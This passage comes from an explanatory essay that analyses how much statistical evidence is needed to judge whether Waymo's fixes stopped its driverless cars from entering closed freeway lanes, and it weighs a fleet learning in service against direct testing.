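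After June, closed freeway lanes were a known hazard. Waymo had described them in a filing, identified causes and written software to deal with them. Construction zones were already familiar in April, but the company learned that spring how badly its cars could handle them. The autumn incidents therefore involved a known hazard rather than an unknown unknown. They show that engineers can identify a hazard without fixing it, and that they also need evidence that the fix works.

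That evidence takes time to collect. Eight incidents in the 37 days up to 6 November is about 0.22 a day. If the update of 6 November had done nothing, the chance of no incident in the next three days would have been 52%. Two weeks without an incident would have been just enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen.

The true wait would be longer, because the incidents are not independent. All 13 spring entries happened on three days. When one car misreads a closure, other cars with the same software are likely to misread it too, so three cars entering one closure may be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Similarly, a classifier repeats its mistake on near-copies of an image.

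### Why the average gave no warning

Waymo's 82% figure applies only to surface streets. Its human benchmark excludes freeways, so the comparison provides no evidence about how safe the cars are there. Reweighting cannot help because the benchmark has no freeway data to reweight, just as the pedestrian detector's training set had no examples of fog.

Waymo's driving system had also changed. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, while the incidents in October and November involved the fifth and sixth. Miles driven on older software and hardware were some evidence about the newer versions, but they could not rule out a new fault or an incomplete repair.

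Closed lanes are also rare, so they have little effect on an average. If one entry in 50 injured somebody, the 24 entries in the two freeway filings would add about half an injury crash to a total of 182, an increase of 0.3%. That would be too small to notice in the average, although nearly all of the extra risk would fall on road workers.

None of the entries caused a crash, so they added nothing to the total. This is limited evidence of safety, because even if 24 independent entries cause no injuries, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an injury per entry is about 12%. The real bound is higher because the incidents were clustered. There is also no human benchmark, since people drive into closed lanes too, but police crash records leave out those that don't end in a crash.

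### Learning from a fleet in service

Waymo's defenders could reply that this is how a safe system should develop. Nobody can prove a very low failure rate in advance, so the realistic choice is whether a fleet learns from its mistakes. In the spring, Waymo restricted freeway driving one day after seven cars entered the closed lanes, and updated its whole driverless fleet within six weeks. A human driver who misreads a closure cannot pass the lesson on to thousands of others. While Waymo was learning about freeways, its cars were probably preventing many injuries on other roads.

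Near misses strengthen this reply because they are much more common than injuries. If one entry in 50 injures someone, counting entries gives engineers 50 times as many events per mile as counting injuries, so they can notice a problem long before anyone is hurt. California took its cars off the freeway on this kind of evidence. The same approach worked less dramatically with floods. According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while still developing a remedy.

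However, engineers need to know the ratio of near misses to injuries to convert one into a rate of the other, and a repair can change that ratio. The June update slowed cars that detected they might be in a construction zone, so entering a zone may have been less dangerous in October than in May. But if the remaining entries are the most dangerous ones, a falling count can overstate the improvement in safety.

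A car may not detect its own near misses, so the company may depend on workers, passengers or the police to report them. Information from outside the car can also prevent near misses. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require more data reporting and let officials close an area to driverless cars during an emergency. Such a closure can keep a car away from a danger that its classifier would not have recognised.

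How much a fleet gains by learning depends on how often its repairs work and how many hazards remain. If each repair succeeds with probability s, each hazard causes an average of 1/s episodes before it disappears. With s = 1/2, each hazard causes an average of two episodes, which may be tolerable for Fleet A, with its ten hazards, if the early episodes are usually harmless. Learning this way does not solve the problem for Fleet B, or for a hazard that kills someone the first time. The case for learning in service is strong on city streets, where Waymo's record is long and good. It is weaker on freeways, where cars travel faster, workers stand close to traffic, and the first repair failed.

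Since Waymo now knows the hazard, it can test for it directly and count closures instead of miles. It could stage closures on a test track, or drive past real ones with a person at the wheel. By the 3/n rule, 300 closures without an error would show with 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than 1% of the closures it meets, provided the test closures resemble the real ones. If the fleet passed 100 closures a night, a 1% error rate would mean one entry a night. To show that the fleet would enter fewer than one a month, Waymo would need about 9,000 closures without an error, and would have to start counting again after a major software change.
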